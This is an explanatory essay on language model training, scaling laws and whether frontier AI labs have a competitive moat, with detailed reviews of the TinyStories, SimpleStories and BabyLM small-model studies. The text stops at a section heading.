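# Small language models, open weights and the competitive position of frontier AI labs

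## How language models are trained, and what could protect a lab that makes them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process to write sentences, answer questions and produce computer code. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, make the most capable models and are known as frontier labs. They spend heavily to train a model and then charge for its use. How long that business can last depends partly on how hard the models are to match, which in turn depends on what goes into making them.

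### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. A token averages about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

A language model is a very long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. The parameters start as random numbers. During training, the model works through a large body of text and, at each position, computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Because the text already contains the correct next token, nobody has to label it, so training can use enormous quantities of text. FineWeb, a public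 collection of web pages, holds about 18.5 trillion tokens.

In the sentence "The dog chased the cat", with each word counted as one token, a half-trained model might predict each word from the ones before it, giving "dog" a probability of 2%, "chased" 5%, the second "the" 50% and "cat" 20%. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so the four losses are 3.91, 3.00, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average is 2.30. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 10. On this sentence the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. No model can achieve this on real text, because the earlier words don't always determine the next one, and the dog could just as well have chased a ball.

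Losses can be compared only when they are measured on the same text split into the same tokens, because smaller fragments are easier to guess one at a time. The loss is also an average that gives a token carrying a fact the same weight as a comma. A model can therefore get much of its score from predicting grammar and stock phrases. These produce fluency (text that reads plausibly), but the model can still lack capability, meaning that it cannot get the facts right or finish a task.

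### What compute buys

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. The standard estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens, because for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. The blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* describes a run with 163 million parameters and 3.2 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. One gaming graphics card, an RTX 3090, completed the run in just over 48 hours.

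What does more compute do to the loss? Over a wide range, the measurements follow a simple curve:

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of many runs. The floor is the part that no amount of compute removes, the dog that might have chased a ball. Everything above it is the reducible loss. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the version 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7. It builds on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that most people know by the name of its model, Chinchilla. Putting numbers into the formula gives this:

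| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.85 | 2.55 | 12.8 |
| 10²² | 0.42 | 2.12 | 8.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.20 | 1.90 | 6.7 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.10 | 1.80 | 6.0 |

To halve the reducible loss, a developer has to multiply compute by 2^(1/α), which is about 87 when α is 0.155. Doubling compute removes only a tenth of the reducible loss. With an α this small, the loss falls steadily, but each step multiplies the compute required. The last step in the table takes ten thousand times as much compute as the first and lowers the loss by 0.10, compared with 0.43 for the first.

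Both sides in the dispute over frontier labs can cite this table. A developer with 10²⁴ operations trails one with 10²⁶ by only 0.10, but would need a hundred times the compute to close that gap. The formula doesn't measure whether the gap matters, which depends on what a customer can do with the better model and not with the other.

The value of α is also less settled than the table suggests. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early and influential study, fitted a curve without a floor and got about 0.054. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) reviewed the later literature and found values near 0.05 almost everywhere that researchers left out the floor, against 0.154 for Chinchilla's reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.05, each halving takes about a million times as much compute. The two figures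 conflict less than they seem to, because 0.05 describes the whole loss and 0.154 only the reducible part. But the floor is itself an estimate, and changing it changes the exponent. When Ferbach and colleagues refitted their own runs with different upper limits on the floor, α moved from 0.048 to 0.074. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a similar result for the effect of model size, where dropping the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two on six models of the Pythia family. The factor of 87 therefore depends on one particular fit. With an α of 0.074 it would be about 12,000, though that curve has a much lower floor and so more loss left to halve.

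The curves are still useful. Ferbach and colleagues report that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) treats scaling laws as planning tools that hold while the architecture, data mixture and tokenizer stay comparable, but can fail when one of them changes.

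A developer with a fixed compute budget also has to choose between a bigger model and more training text. The Chinchilla paper's fuller formula has two terms above the floor, one that shrinks as the model gains parameters and one that shrinks as it gets more text. The best split is the point where a little more compute spent on either would help equally. Zhao gives a toy example in which the model term is inversely proportional to the square root of the parameter count, and the data term to the fourth root of the token count. In that case, a budget a thousand times larger should go into a model ten times larger and a hundred times as much text. In Chinchilla's own fit, model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, which led to a working rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A lab therefore needs enough text as well as chips to compete. If it runs out of good new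 text, it can repeat the old text or generate more by machine, but Zhao notes that repeated tokens are worth less than fresh ones and that badly filtered synthetic text (text written by another model) can amplify a model's biases.

Better training methods have the same effect as extra compute. Ferbach and colleagues designed a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, and compared it with the usual one on models from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The usual optimizer needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss, but the long-run exponent was practically the same for both. Researchers express such gains as effective compute, the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods and data. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed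 for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

### Training a model and running one

The first stage, pretraining, uses bulk text to train a model to continue any passage in a likely way, which is not the same as answering a question. In post-training, developers adjust the same parameters using example conversations, human judgments of which answer is better, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. The next stage, inference, is running the finished model to produce text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, takes students through these stages in order as they build a small chatbot.

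Inference takes far less computation than training. Generating a token requires about two operations per parameter, a third of what training requires per token, and training processes far more tokens than an answer contains. At the speed of the 48-hour run above, about 18 trillion operations a second, the same graphics card would need around 150 years to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. It could do the arithmetic for a 1,000-token answer in about a second, though in practice the answer would take somewhat longer because the card also has to move the parameters through its memory. Someone who runs an impressive model on a home computer has shown that the parameters fit on the machine, but whoever trained the model had to pay for the much larger computation that training required.

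A small model that is easy to run can still be expensive to train. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates which model reaches a given quality with the least total compute for training and inference. Chinchilla's rule holds for a model that will get little use. If demand will be heavy, a smaller model trained on more tokens takes less compute overall, because the extra training happens only once and the model uses less compute for every answer.

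A lab can also deliberately use a lot of compute on inference. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 20%, ten attempts give an 89% chance. Zhao points out that this depends heavily on the attempts being independent and on having a way to recognise the right answer, which is available for a program with tests but mostly not for an essay. Where it is available, a lab with more computers can sell better answers from the same parameters.

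### Open weights and moats

A model's parameters are a file of numbers, so its developer can give them away. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or the Chinese families Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. A fully open model (Lambert says "open source"), such as Pythia or OLMo, also comes with its training data and code, so that others can repeat the training or study it. Some releases fall in between, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their data. Claude and GPT are available only through their makers' services.

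Releasing a model's weights gives others the trained model but not the recipe for training it, so they can adapt the model but can't easily make its successor. Open weights are also not always free to use. DeepSeek's licence allows practically any use, whereas Kimi K3's requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in revenue.

Investors call a lasting advantage a moat if it lets a firm keep its customers and profits even when rivals try to copy it. Scepticism about moats in the AI industry goes back at least to a Google employee's memo that leaked in 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, though they disagreed with it. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital*, reported the analyst Benedict Evans's narrower view that money is the leading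 labs' only moat.

There are four serious candidates for what could protect a lab, and three of them correspond to parts of the scaling formula. One is private data, meaning text that competitors cannot collect, such as licensed archives, users' conversations or solutions that a lab pays experts to write. It protects a lab only while rivals can't get the same benefit another way, such as by distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

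Compute is the most visible thing that could protect a lab, and the access to capital that Evans mentions is largely access to compute. Matching a leading lab's compute is expensive, but because the scaling exponent is small, a competitor with much less compute may be only slightly behind.

Unpublished methods would raise a lab's effective compute without raising anyone else's. If the compute that public methods need for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a secret method that halves a lab's compute needs would give it a lead of about eight months, after which it would need another to stay ahead. Opinions differ on where such secrets would be found. The essay *Model Maker Moats* attributes recent gains in pretraining to compute and data, with no change in the basic objective, and reports more change in post-training algorithms.

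The last possible protection, customers and the products around the model, is not part of the formula. van Duijn and colleagues describe an AI agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that writes its prompts, calls other software and keeps track of the work. A company that has fitted such a system to its own files and habits may not switch when an equally good model appears. MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data*, an investor newsletter, asks how anyone would recognise a moat if all the frontier labs had similar compute, data and talent. On that assumption, a lab's protection comes mostly from its customers and products.

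### The case against the labs

Some argue that frontier labs have no durable advantage because small models write well and cost little to train, and rivals give away models nearly as strong as the best. On this view, nobody will keep paying a premium for something that others can build cheaply or download. State of AI's *The Frontier Labs Are Selling You Inventory and Calling It a Moat* (2026) makes a market version of this argument, citing a 99% fall in model prices over three years and open-weight models that lag the frontier by six months.

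The claim that small models can write well rests on experiments, so evaluating it requires knowing what kind of text the models wrote, who judged it, and whether a larger model wrote the training data, in which case someone else paid part of the cost. The argument that these models threaten frontier labs also depends on an unstated step from fluency to capability. A cheap model that can tell a coherent story threatens a lab that sells working software only if the ability to write stories brings the ability to write software with it, or if the second ability is also cheap to produce.

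The premise about free rivals seems sounder, since anyone can download the weights. Researchers need to measure how far behind these models are and on which tasks, and to find out whether their makers could keep up without a stronger model's outputs to train on. Even if a free model caught up, that would not settle the conclusion, which is about customers and profits. The evidence for it has to come from what buyers do once they can get a cheaper model of similar quality.

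## TinyStories: coherent stories from models under 35 million parameters

Much of the evidence that small models can write well goes back to *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023), an experiment at Microsoft Research. Models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely keep a passage coherent for more than a few words, even after long training on large collections of text. English might have been too hard for models of that size, or the text might have been so varied that they had to learn about chemistry, football and legal notices while still learning how sentences work. To find out which, Eldan and Li needed text with ordinary grammar and very little else to learn, so they used stories that a child of three or four would understand.

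### Three random words per story

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the TinyStories corpus. Models like these, asked only for a story, repeatedly produce much the same one, even when set to choose words more randomly. Newer models still do this. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 11 words, including the names Elias and Mara and words for lighthouses and clockmakers, appeared in 88.3% of them.

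Eldan and Li therefore built variety into the prompts. They collected about 1,500 basic words, and for each story they drew a verb, a noun and an adjective at random and told the model to use all three. They also drew a random set of plot features, such as a dialogue, a twist, a moral or a bad ending. If the list were split evenly among verbs, nouns and adjectives, it would allow 125 million word combinations before counting the features. One prompt included the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", with instructions for a dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl called Lily who decorates her room in an ancient house, until a thunderstorm brings the roof down on the decorations. The version of the corpus that later researchers used has 4.9 million stories averaging 187 tokens, or about 920 million tokens in total.

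Eldan and Li trained models of roughly 1 million to 35 million parameters on these stories. Training each one took at most 30 hours on a single V100, a data-centre graphics card. They also trained some larger models for comparison.

### GPT-4 as the teacher

Standard tests mostly require one-word answers, which are a poor measure of storytelling, so Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade the models' stories as a teacher would. They wrote about 50 story openings by hand, most of which stopped mid-sentence, and each model completed every opening ten times. GPT-4 scored each completion out of ten for grammar, consistency with the opening and creativity.

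The table gives the averages for four models that differ only in width, which is how many numbers a model uses to represent each token. Each model has four layers, or successive stages of calculation.

| Model | Loss on unseen stories | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64 | 2.26 | 5.31 | 3.77 | 3.97 |
| Width 256 | 1.47 | 7.64 | 7.76 | 6.32 |
| Width 512 | 1.27 | 8.35 | 8.50 | 6.75 |
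| Width 768 | 1.20 | 8.43 | 9.01 | 6.89 |
| GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) | – | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | – | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

Grammar levels off first. Going from width 512 to 768 adds only 0.08 to the grammar score but 0.51 to consistency. At width 768, grammar is within about a third of a point of GPT-4, while creativity is still 1.32 points short. Making the models bigger hardly improved creativity, and the highest score was 7.13, at width 1,024 with eight layers.

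The model in the width-768 row is called TinyStories-33M, but *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) puts its size at 68 million parameters. The difference is mostly the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and a width of 768, the table has 38.6 million parameters. Even by the larger count, GPT-2-large is 11 times as big as TinyStories-33M, and it wrote worse stories.

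An example shows the gap more clearly than the marks do. In one story opening, Tom serves Jane some soup, she makes a face at the first spoonful, and the text stops at "The soup is". A model with 28 million parameters continues with Jane saying "I don't like this soup. It is too bitter", after which Tom apologises and finds her some bread and cheese. GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, writes that the soup is too old. Tom then tells Jane that her soup has to be fresh like her daughter, and the scene ends with someone shouting that they like their soup both old and fresh.

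The small models also picked up a little common sense, and the larger ones generally picked up more. When Alice asks whether cows can fly, the models with 1 million and 2.5 million parameters have her mother say yes, and those with 28 million and 33 million have her say no. The 28-million model answers that people in France speak English, while the 33-million model correctly answers French. When Lily likes cats and dogs and her mother refuses her a dog, the 28-million and 33-million models have her ask her father for a cat, but the 2.5-million model has her ask for a dog again. Eldan and Li noticed that knowledge of facts depended more on a model's width, while keeping track of who was doing what depended more on the number of layers.

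To test whether the models were just reciting their training data, Eldan and Li cut 100 training stories short, let the models finish them and compared the new endings with the corpus. Most of the four- and five-word sequences in the new endings appeared nowhere in the training data. For one ending, they printed the closest match among all the training stories, which shared 29% of its word pairs. In both texts, a boy annoys a girl and her doll, with a laser in one and a horn in the other. Eldan and Li concede that they can't rule out this looser copying, in which a model reuses a plot and changes the details.

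### The same experiment with harder words

In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) tested whether small models, like small children, learn best from simple language. Some researchers had drawn that conclusion from TinyStories, though Eldan and Li had not tested it. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick rebuilt the corpus twice with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For LlamaTales-Jr, they followed the original recipe. For LlamaTales-GRE, they kept the three random words and the plot features but prompted the model to write stories for college graduates, with words such as "verisimilitude" and "itinerant" from the vocabulary of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. They added the original TinyStories and a sample of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, for a total of four corpora of about a billion tokens each.

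| Corpus | Reading level (US school grade) | Coherence of the text (out of 100) | Distinct four-token sequences | Average uses of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 2.4 | 90.1 | 88 million | 10.5 |
| LlamaTales-Jr | 2.2 | 89.5 | 110 million | 9.1 |
| LlamaTales-GRE | 9.6 | 94.4 | 161 million | 6.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 10.7 | 77.4 | 574 million | 1.7 |

(The last column is the number of tokens divided by the number of distinct sequences.)

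The researchers trained six models on each corpus for ten passes through the text. The models ranged from 262,000 to 33 million parameters, excluding the embedding table. Each model then continued 1,000 openings of 50 tokens, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored the continuations for coherence.

Training on harder words did not make the small models less coherent. The 33-million-parameter model trained on the college-level stories continued openings from that corpus about as coherently as Llama-3.1-70B, a model about 2,000 times its size. It scored above 85 out of 100 after a single pass through its training data, while models trained on children's stories started lower and needed several passes to catch up. The models trained on web pages did much worse, although the web pages are about as hard to read as the college-level stories. Machine-written sports reports, news and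 history gave the same pattern as the stories.

The repetitiveness of the training text did predict success. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick divided the coherence of a model's output by the coherence of its training text and called the ratio learnability, so a value near 1 means the two are about equally coherent. The ratio was close to 1 for the machine-written corpora and well below 1 for web text, which has far more distinct token sequences.

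This is good evidence against the reading-level explanation, and somewhat weaker evidence that the number of distinct sequences is itself the explanation. The data points fall into two clusters, machine-written text and web text, which differ in many other ways. Within the machine-written cluster, the models learned the college-level stories fastest, even though those stories have the most distinct sequences. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick treat the count as a proxy for a broader kind of predictability, which seems right.

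In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) had a Llama model rewrite 2 billion tokens of web text in plainer English while keeping the subject matter, then trained separate models of 28 million to 500 million parameters on each version. Perplexity rose less steeply on the plain version as the models got smaller. This cannot be credited to readability alone, because the rewriting also roughly halved the number of distinct words, which made the text more predictable. The plain version did little to improve capability. After further training on seven language-understanding tasks, the 28-million-parameter models averaged 67.4 with the original text and 67.1 with the plain one. Without that further training, models trained on the original text often did better on questions about the world and on keeping track of objects in a story. At 79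 million parameters, the tracking scores were 28.9% with the original text and 20.7% with the plain one, compared with 20% for guessing.

The small models in the retest became less coherent when given openings from a corpus they weren't trained on, except between TinyStories and its near-copy LlamaTales-Jr. In one TinyStories opening, Lily and her friend Tom find a box in the park with a sign promising a prize inside. Models trained on children's stories put chocolate, a puppy or a monster in the box. The 33-million-parameter model trained on college-level stories drops the box from the story, gives Lily an Instagram blog and at one point makes her a bird. Its sentences are mostly grammatical but don't form a coherent story. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick did not try training on a mixture of corpora, which might have helped.

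### Why a narrow corpus makes fluency cheap

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 33 million parameters can store about 15 megabytes. This is far too little to hold TinyStories, let alone the web, so the model can only do well by finding patterns that apply in many places.

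Grammar is that kind of pattern. Once a model learns that a singular subject takes a singular verb, it can use the rule in nearly every sentence. Facts are different, because knowing the capital of Peru doesn't help with the capital of Chad. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database, even with 100 passes through the data. Training on web text pushes a small model to divide its parameters among grammar, names, dates and jargon, since learning each of them lowers the loss a little. Children's stories contain little to learn except grammar and a few kinds of plot, so a model trained on them can use most of its parameters for those.

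A narrow corpus is also repetitive. Finke and colleagues found that 59% of the stories in TinyStories contain the words "once upon a time", and 17% contain "a little girl named". Very few continuations are likely after such an opening, and the model sees the same ones thousands of times.

The losses show how easy the text is to predict. The width-768 model reached a loss of 1.20, equivalent to a perplexity of 3.3. That loss is below the floor of 1.7 in the previous section's scaling formula because children's stories are much more predictable than the general text behind that formula. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick provide a fairer comparison, because they ran the same three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on all four corpora. The average perplexity was 3.9 on TinyStories, 5.5 on the college-level stories and 9.3 on the web pages.

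*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast a model's loss falls with more data from two properties of the text alone. One is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows. The other is how much more certain the next token becomes as the model sees more of the preceding text. The predictions closely matched the measured curves for models trained on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

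SimpleStories, a successor corpus by Finke and colleagues, suggests that the training text can be somewhat broader than TinyStories. They had GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, write about 2 million stories each in English and Japanese. Instead of three random words, each prompt set a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative device, and often the first letter of the story. The most common four-word phrase in the English version, "took a deep breath", occurs in only 7.5% of the stories. A model with 35 million parameters in total still scored higher than TinyStories-33M for originality, coherence, grammar and overall quality, after at most 12 hours of training on one A100 GPU.

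But part of that improvement came from narrowing the vocabulary. Finke and colleagues gave their models 4,096 tokens chosen to suit the stories, which added about 27 points out of 100 to coherence compared with GPT-2's vocabulary. Other groups have applied the approach to languages with less text available. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) provides synthetic stories in 17 South Asian languages, and *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) trains small Romanian models on machine-written fables.

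### The result as evidence against moats

The comparison that made TinyStories famous favored the small models. Eldan and Li's openings were all simple children's stories, the kind of text the small models had trained on, while GPT-2 had learned from general web pages. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick also gave the small models openings from web text, and the coherence of their stories did not carry over. Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, could continue both children's stories and college-level ones without special training on either corpus. Frontier labs sell models that can handle requests nobody planned for, an ability the small models gave up.

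Eldan and Li suggest that a company could train a customer-service chatbot on a large set of invented calls. If real calls stayed on script, a tiny model might be enough for this narrow job, and a frontier lab would lose the sale. But real callers wander off script, and a chatbot that rambles when they do would be worse than no chatbot. None of these studies tested such a product.

The grades should be discounted somewhat, because GPT models wrote the training stories and GPT-4 graded the results, including its own work in the GPT-4 row. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge favors models trained on its own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each wrote training answers for copies of the same small model, and then all three judged the copies against one another. When GPT-4o and Gemini were the judges, each one's win rate for the copy it had trained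 was about 24% to 28% higher than the average of the two judges' rates for that copy. The bias was worst for the smallest models and on subjective questions, and both conditions apply to grading stories by tiny models.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's retest is a partial check, because it used a Llama model as the judge and still found that models trained on GPT's stories were coherent. It is only partial because Li and colleagues found almost no such bias between GPT-4o and Llama, although both showed it against Gemini, so the two may prefer the same style. For the LlamaTales corpora, a Llama model was again both author and judge. Still, the small models beat GPT-2-large by two to three points out of ten, which is a large gap for a preference in style to explain, and readers can compare the two soup stories themselves.

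The 30 hours on one card don't include the largest computation in the recipe, training the model that writes the stories, which someone else had already done. The figures from the retest allow a rough estimate, using the formulas in the previous section. Training the 33-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Writing a billion tokens of stories with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹, eight times as many. Training that Llama model on its 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³, some 360,000 times as many as training the small model.

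The teacher's owner is still exposed to competition. People who use an existing model to write a corpus pay only for generating the text, not for developing the model, and they may not need the strongest one. Eldan and Li used OpenAI's best models of 2023. Two years later, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick got children's stories of nearly the same coherence (89.5 against 90.1) from a model that anyone could download. Training on a stronger model's answers becomes a commercial issue for the labs when a competitor wants a corpus of working software or sound medical advice, because the teacher must already be able to produce those things.

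## The BabyLM challenge: what 100 million words teach and what they do not

The BabyLM challenge, a research contest held every year since 2023, limits the amount of training text but keeps ordinary English, unlike TinyStories, which narrowed the language to make it easier to learn. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. By one estimate, a child has heard roughly 100 million words by the age of 13. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) compares that estimate with the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3, which is about 110,000 times as much text.

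*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the current rules. The official corpus has about 28 million words of speech to and by children, 26 million from children's books, 22 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia and 8 million from recorded conversations. Entrants may substitute other text of the same length, including text written by a larger model, but every word of that text counts towards the limit. Help from a larger model has not given entrants much of an advantage so far. In 2025 a separate track let entrants train with feedback from a Llama model, and none of their models beat the best ones in the Strict track.

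Since 2025 the challenge has also limited repetition to about ten passes through the corpus. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that a thousand-word article read ten times counts as a thousand words of corpus but ten thousand words of exposure. The organisers added the limit because in 2024 the entrants who used more compute tended to score higher, even with so little text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes that correlation as strong.

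### Four tests

BLiMP tests grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A pair might be "The dogs near the house bark" and "The dogs near the house barks", and the model is marked correct if it gives the first sentence the higher probability. The two sentences mean the same thing, so the comparison mostly isolates the grammar.

EWoK, short for Elements of World Knowledge, tests basic common sense. Each item has two situations and two conclusions, and the model has to match them. For example, if Mia puts a cup on top of a book, the cup is above the book. If she puts it under the book, the book is above the cup. A model can't do well by always favoring the more common-sounding conclusion, because each conclusion fits one situation and not the other.

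COMPS tests knowledge of the properties of things. The model should give "A beaver has a flat tail" a higher probability than "A squirrel has a flat tail". Some items add an invented word. If a wug is a beaver, then a wug has a flat tail too.

Entity tracking tests whether a model can follow changes to what each box contains. Suppose Box 1 contains a key and Box 2 contains an apple, and someone moves the key to Box 2. The model should then give "the apple and the key" a higher probability than four other descriptions of Box 2. The wrong answers include what the box used to contain and what is in the box next to it. Random guessing scores 20% on this test and 50% on the other three.

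None of the four requires a model to write anything. A model that rates the right sentence above a wrong one might still not produce the right one on its own, so these scores can't be compared directly with the TinyStories models' marks.

### Results with 100 million words

The organisers' simplest baseline for 2026 is a GPT-2 model with 98 million parameters. In 2025, the best-performing models were baselines. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of that year's Strict prize for language tasks averaged 58.4, while retrained versions of GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, averaged up to 63.0. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next token and to fill in gaps.

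Three papers describe new model designs. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (Meyer, 2026) presents SubSegDeBERTa, which learns how to split words into pieces during training. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) describes a model that uses one of its parts to represent relations between words. When the paper was written, in about September, the model ranked sixth of 55 in the track overall and had the highest EWoK score. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) presents RecursiveGPT-Large, which runs the same layer many times.

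| Model | BLiMP | EWoK | COMPS | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| GPT-2 baseline | 74.7 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 16.9 |
| GPT-BERT, next-token version (2025) | 79.3 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| SubSegDeBERTa (2026) | 78.2 | 55.4 | 57.8 | 22.3 |
| Relational attention, 16 layers (2026) | 79.5 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 20.9 |
| RecursiveGPT-Large (2026) | 80.7 | 55.0 | 60.3 | 32.7 |

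(The GPT-BERT and RecursiveGPT scores are the ones that Gülbahar and colleagues report, and they used the 2025 version of the test software for at least BLiMP and COMPS.)

The GPT-2 baseline's score on BLiMP is about halfway between chance and a perfect score. On EWoK and COMPS it is only about a tenth of the way, and even the best scores in the table are only about a fifth of the way. The contrast is starker with 10 million words, where Meyer reports baseline scores of 65.2 on BLiMP, 50.6 on EWoK and 51.8 on COMPS. At that size the model has learned a fair amount of grammar but does hardly better than chance on the other two tests.

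*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that individual people score close to 90% on BLiMP. The small models score lower, but so do some very large ones. Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The small models were still behind the Llama model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, even with extra training for those tasks.

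The entity tracking column is much less reliable. Brasoveanu and colleagues trained one of their models three times, changing only the random starting point, and got scores of 20.8, 20.8 and 33.6, so a difference of ten points between two models on this test could be luck. GPT-BERT scores higher with 10 million words (34.6) than with 100 million (30.9). The baseline's 16.9 is worse than guessing. Several of the wrong answers repeat phrases from earlier in the passage, which may make the model more likely to choose them.

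### Why grammar comes first

The gap between grammar and knowledge comes mostly from how often each appears in the text. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) counted 344,000 different words in a 37-million-word sample of the BabyLM corpus. Sentences in the sample average 7.5 words, so it has about 4.9 million of them.

By Zipf's law, a rule of thumb for word frequencies, the second most common word in a text occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. Applied to this sample, the rule gives the following rough counts:

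| Rank of the word | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 million |
| 100 | 28,000 |
| 10,000 | 280 |
| 100,000 | 28 |

Suppose "platypus" is the 10,000th most common word, and one in a hundred of its mentions says that platypuses lay eggs. In 100 million words, the model gets about three chances to learn this fact. Suppose also that one sentence in five shows a verb agreeing with its subject. The model then gets about a million chances to learn the rule, spread over thousands of different nouns and verbs, so it can apply the rule to a noun it has hardly seen. Training on the text ten times gives the model thirty chances to learn that platypuses lay eggs, but all from the same three sentences.

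The effects on the training loss are just as unequal. If learning the fact raises the probability of "eggs" from 1% to 50% in three places, the average loss per word falls by 3 × ln(50) / 37 million, or about 0.0000003. If learning the rule raises the probability of the correct verb form from 50% to 99% in a million places, the loss falls by about 0.018. The second reduction is roughly 58,000 times as large, so training pushes the parameters towards the rule long before it has much effect on the fact about the platypus.

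With 15 trillion tokens of similar text, the platypus fact would appear about 900,000 times, so a fact that is rare in the small corpus becomes common in the large one. Facts that appear only three times in the large corpus are about 300,000 times rarer than the platypus fact. Most of the benefit of the extra text comes from covering rarer facts like these.

If frequency is the explanation, small models should also be bad at rare grammar, and they are. Bazin and colleagues review a test of constructions that children seldom hear, on which a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. Models of this kind barely beat guessing at forming questions when trained on up to 50 million words. By contrast, studies that Bazin and colleagues cite have children processing syntax like adults by about five, after some 50 million words. Common patterns are therefore easier for small models to learn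 than rare ones, and BLiMP tests mostly common ones.

Vaira and colleagues trained the same models on BabyLM text and on a corpus with more facts in it, the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, using equal numbers of words. The BabyLM models scored higher in all 20 comparisons on BLiMP, usually by between 6 and 11 points. On EWoK the two were practically level, presumably because the encyclopaedia doesn't explain everyday events such as what happens when someone puts a cup on a book. The Britannica models mostly did better at entity tracking, but the size of that lead varied widely between training runs.

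The grammar result may not hold for every formal text. In one study that Bazin and colleagues review, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of speech around children got the same BLiMP score as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text.

### How much a parameter can store

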